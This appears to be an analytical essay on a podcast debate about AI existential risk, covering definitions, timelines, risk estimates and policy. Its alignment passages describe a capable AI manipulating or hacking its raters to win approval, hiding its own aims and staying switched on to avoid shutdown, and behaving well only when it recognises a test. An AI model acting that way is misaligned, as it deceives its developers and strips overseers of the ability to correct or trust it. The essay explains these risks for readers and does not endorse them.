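The hosts spent 25 minutes defining terms, longer than on any other part, and then went through scenarios, pathways to extinction and the assumptions behind them. They gave their own positions at 58:45 and debated them in general for 23 minutes. They then took up narrower questions, including whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe within five years and whether anyone could control an AGI, for about nine minutes each. They discussed alignment and current policy last.

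The long definitions were probably worth the time, since someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% may mean extinction, a permanent collapse or neither. Krohn, a friend of Harris's, said he had not heard a more detailed discussion of the subject anywhere. The published outline lists topics and times but no arguments, so the hosts' reasons have to come from interviews they gave before and afterwards.

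The reading list has eight titles. Several appear to classify the dangers, including "Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI", "Clarifying AI X-risk" and the self-mocking "AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment". "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" seems meant for the people who build AI systems.

"Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor" is the closest to Skynet Today's old concerns. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without causing it alone. For example, software that floods the news with fake reports could make a nuclear crisis harder to calm. If that is right, some of the everyday harms that people contrast with existential risk are also part of it. No title on the list is openly sceptical, although the hosts had discussed an article called "The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk" that summer.

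### Outer and inner alignment

Near the end, the hosts spent four and a half minutes on outer and inner alignment, the two halves of the problem of getting an AI to do what people want. Harris had explained both to Krohn that April, in Super Data Science's *GPT-4* (2023). Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would still turn out well if a very capable system pursued it as hard as possible. A famous example of failure is an AI told to make as many paperclips as it can, which ends up taking the iron from people's blood. Inner alignment means making sure the system is actually pursuing the goal its developers chose.

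Harris also gave a more realistic example of the outer problem. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on people's approval of its answers. A weak system can win approval only by answering well, but a much stronger one might find it easier to manipulate the raters or hack their computers. In 2026, the podcast covered a small-scale example of the same weakness, in which a company accidentally graded a model's written reasoning.

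He used evolution to explain the inner problem. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, yet people pursue art and conversation, and they invented contraception. An AI might likewise develop its own aims during training. If it understood its situation, it might also hide them, because its developers would shut down a system that openly ignored its instructions. Almost any aim would give it a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since it could achieve nothing once it was off.

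Evolution is good evidence that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another, but it is poor evidence of how often this will happen in AI, because developers can test and inspect what they build, and evolution has no equivalent step. Krohn made a version of this point when he said that engineers have a record of every connection in an artificial network, which nobody has for a human brain. Harris accepted that this helps but thought researchers were far from being able to interpret those connections. He said they could use another 20 years on such problems and might not have them.

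### Kurenkov changes his mind

At the time of the debate, Kurenkov still thought that human-level AI might be decades away. He changed his mind around the spring of 2024. A couple of months later, he told the Super Data Science Podcast that he "could easily see it happening in two or three years". He said it felt almost like knowing that a meteor was coming.

His earlier doubts had been technical, and some of the obstacles had since shrunk. ChatGPT could at first take in only about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, but by mid-2024 Google's Gemini could take in a million. He was also struck by how much money and talent companies were putting into the remaining problems, and he saw no sign that progress was about to stop.

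The shrinking obstacles are a better reason than the money and talent going into research, which don't guarantee results. Kurenkov himself mentioned a counterexample, airline travel, which improved quickly and then levelled off even though many clever people were still working on it.

He had moved closer to Harris's view on timing but was still much less worried. He expected some things to get better and others worse, as with earlier technologies. The industrial revolution put people out of work but improved life in the long run, and his parents had lived in the Soviet Union, under conditions most people no longer face. This is a fair reply to general pessimism about the future, but it is weaker against Harris's particular fear, because steam engines and smartphones had no aims of their own and could not resist being switched off.

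### How worried is Harris?

Kurenkov told Krohn that reasonable people like Jeremie Harris believed "things like" a 20% chance that AI would kill half of humanity within three years. He wondered how anyone who believed that could sleep at night. The figure is second-hand, and "things like" leaves it unclear whether Harris ever gave that number or Kurenkov was just conveying how worried such people are.

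Harris's own statements are vaguer. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview about Gladstone's 2024 report, he said the risks could reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction if nobody managed them properly, though "we can't be certain". He gave no percentage and insisted the problem could be solved.

He did reluctantly give numbers to The Cognitive Revolution in February 2026. He said his stock answer for years had been that anything from 10% to 90% was reasonable. He was talking mainly about people losing control of a superintelligence, but he doubted that his figure for outright doom would be very different. The figure for doom ought to be lower, unless losing control would nearly always be fatal. On timing, 2027 and 2030 both seemed plausible to him, and 2035 seemed "a bit far".

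Harris thinks people who put the risk below 10% have homework to do, because many of the scenarios are less crazy than they sound. He also distrusts anyone above 90%, himself included, since he has often been wrong about things he was sure of. Kurenkov's 20% falls between those limits, as almost any figure would. Harris tries to be a "happy warrior", and he pointed out that he had chosen to have a daughter after AI took off, knowing what he feared. This partly answers Kurenkov's question about sleeping at night.

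### Is a 1% chance enough?

As Krohn summarised it, Harris believes that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would justify putting some resources into prevention. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, so in expectation the risk is as bad as a disaster certain to kill that many. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.99% would save an expected 800,000 lives, not counting anyone not yet born.

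It is hard to know whether a programme would cut the risk at all. A fund for testing models might achieve nothing, and a government project to build superintelligence safely might speed up a race. Someone also has to choose the 1% figure. Engineers can estimate how often bridges will fail from past failures, but there is no such record for human extinction.

For these reasons the argument supports modest spending better than drastic laws. It easily justifies paying for a study like Gladstone's. To justify the limit on training that Gladstone proposed, one would also have to show that the limit would work and that its benefits would outweigh the losses it caused.

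Kurenkov told Krohn in 2024 that the world needs people working to avert the worst outcomes, even if he didn't share their level of concern. In June 2026 he told Super Data Science that people are drawn to exciting stories about extinction and overlook duller harms that are certain to happen, such as AI-powered scams and people becoming so attached to chatbots that they lose the ability to socialise. He may be right about what people notice, but a government can pay for work on both scams and loss of control.

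Few people in the debate now put the risk as low as 1%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation post had drawn over 110 million views. Unlike Harris's figure, Hubinger's refers to a definite event within a set period. It is still a judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from someone who knows the systems well and whose employer sells them.

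### Will progress level off?

In 2024 Kurenkov acknowledged that he might be wrong about human-level AI, because growth that looks exponential can turn out to be logistic, slowing as it nears a ceiling. The two are hard to tell apart early on. In logistic growth the percentage rate of increase is k(1 − x/L), where k is the starting rate, x is the present level and L is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, this rate has fallen by only a tenth, which noisy data could easily hide.

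A slow year is just as hard to interpret. Kurenkov pointed out that GPT-4 had been out for more than a year and that the best models were still at about its level, but that level soon proved not to be the ceiling. On the Super Data Science Podcast, he recalled that in 2023 models could write small functions, and people were amazed when one produced the game Pong. His company adopted the coding agent Claude Code around June 2025, when such tools could finish tasks under close supervision. A year later, they were starting to work without close supervision and could complete tasks too long for METR's standard test to measure.

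Expert opinion has shifted back and forth more than the technology has. The podcaster Wiblin (2026) describes how forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI became much earlier in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, but by the end of the year were later than before the shift. In July 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI improving itself probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. Ord could still be right about both, but progress has plainly not levelled off so far, and he was speaking two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

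Kurenkov's "two or three years" run out between July 2026 and July 2027. In 2024 he said that AI still needed the ability to work independently for a while, which it now has. He said it also needed a full range of senses and, ideally, movement, and robots are behind on this. In June 2026 he said that humanoid robots still couldn't do basic chores, though he thought the technology might be ready in two or three years, rather than the decade he would once have predicted.

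Whether his forecast has come true also depends on what counts as AGI, and Kurenkov complains that people who use the term almost never define it. If "general" just means able to do many different things, he said, AGI arrived with GPT-3 or earlier, well before he made the forecast. If AGI means AI that has fundamentally transformed society, it is still to come. Krohn won't use the term until a machine can do plumbing.

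Kurenkov is now sceptical of superintelligence, which is consistent with his forecast, since AI could match people without going far beyond them. He argues that physics and computation impose limits, and that even a brilliant system must run experiments to learn anything new about the world. Experience in medicine supports this. Abhi Mahajan, who works on AI for cancer treatment, told The Cognitive Revolution that tens of thousands of doctoral students already produce very good ideas, most of which are too expensive to test. The Last Week in AI podcast's notes on Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) mention big gains in designing proteins, but a laboratory still had to check them.

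Kurenkov's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly cure every disease, but it is much weaker for software. Mahajan made the contrast himself, saying that feedback in mathematics and code is cheap and easy to get. A program that tries to break into a computer gets immediate feedback on whether it succeeded. Harris's fears about loss of control depend heavily on hacking and deception, and neither requires a clinical trial, so the argument gives much less reason to doubt that AI could become dangerous.

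### Disasters that never happen

Krohn argued that the debate would be hard to settle even afterwards. If governments spend heavily on prevention, AGI arrives and nothing terrible happens, the people who called for the spending will say it worked, and the sceptics will say there was never any danger.

He was right that survival alone can't settle the matter, because both explanations predict it equally well. Survival does count against anyone who said that the danger was overwhelming and prevention was useless. Some averted disasters also leave evidence. For example, people could tell that the Firefox bugs Mozilla fixed with Claude Mythos were real without waiting for an attack.

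For loss of control, the best equivalent would be a safety test that caught a model deceiving its developers before release. Such tests are becoming less reliable. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told Harris that Anthropic had found its new model highly aware that it was being tested, and that OpenAI lacked tasks long enough to show how independently its new model could work. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, as Harris had described to Krohn in 2023.

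Both hosts used nuclear weapons as a precedent. Kurenkov cited the Cold War as an example of "humanity getting it right". Harris told a story about the physicist Richard Feynman, who looked at New York's skyscrapers and felt sad because he thought a nuclear war would soon destroy them. Harris took the story as a warning against certainty, since Feynman had good reasons and was wrong. But the absence of a nuclear war doesn't show whether good policy or luck prevented one.

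Harris has little faith in the treaties that followed. He believes countries gave up nuclear weapons only when they had more than enough left to destroy everyone, and that an AI treaty would need far closer inspection than the United States and China would trust each other to allow. He thinks American companies are already "racing to the bottom" on safety and can't slow down while China is a few months behind, so he wants the United States to be able to retaliate. If China could switch off the American power grid, for instance, Washington should be able to do the same to Beijing and then turn the power back on. He admits this is "not a pretty theory". Krohn's problem also applies, because if China never attacks the grid, nobody will know whether the threat of retaliation was the reason.
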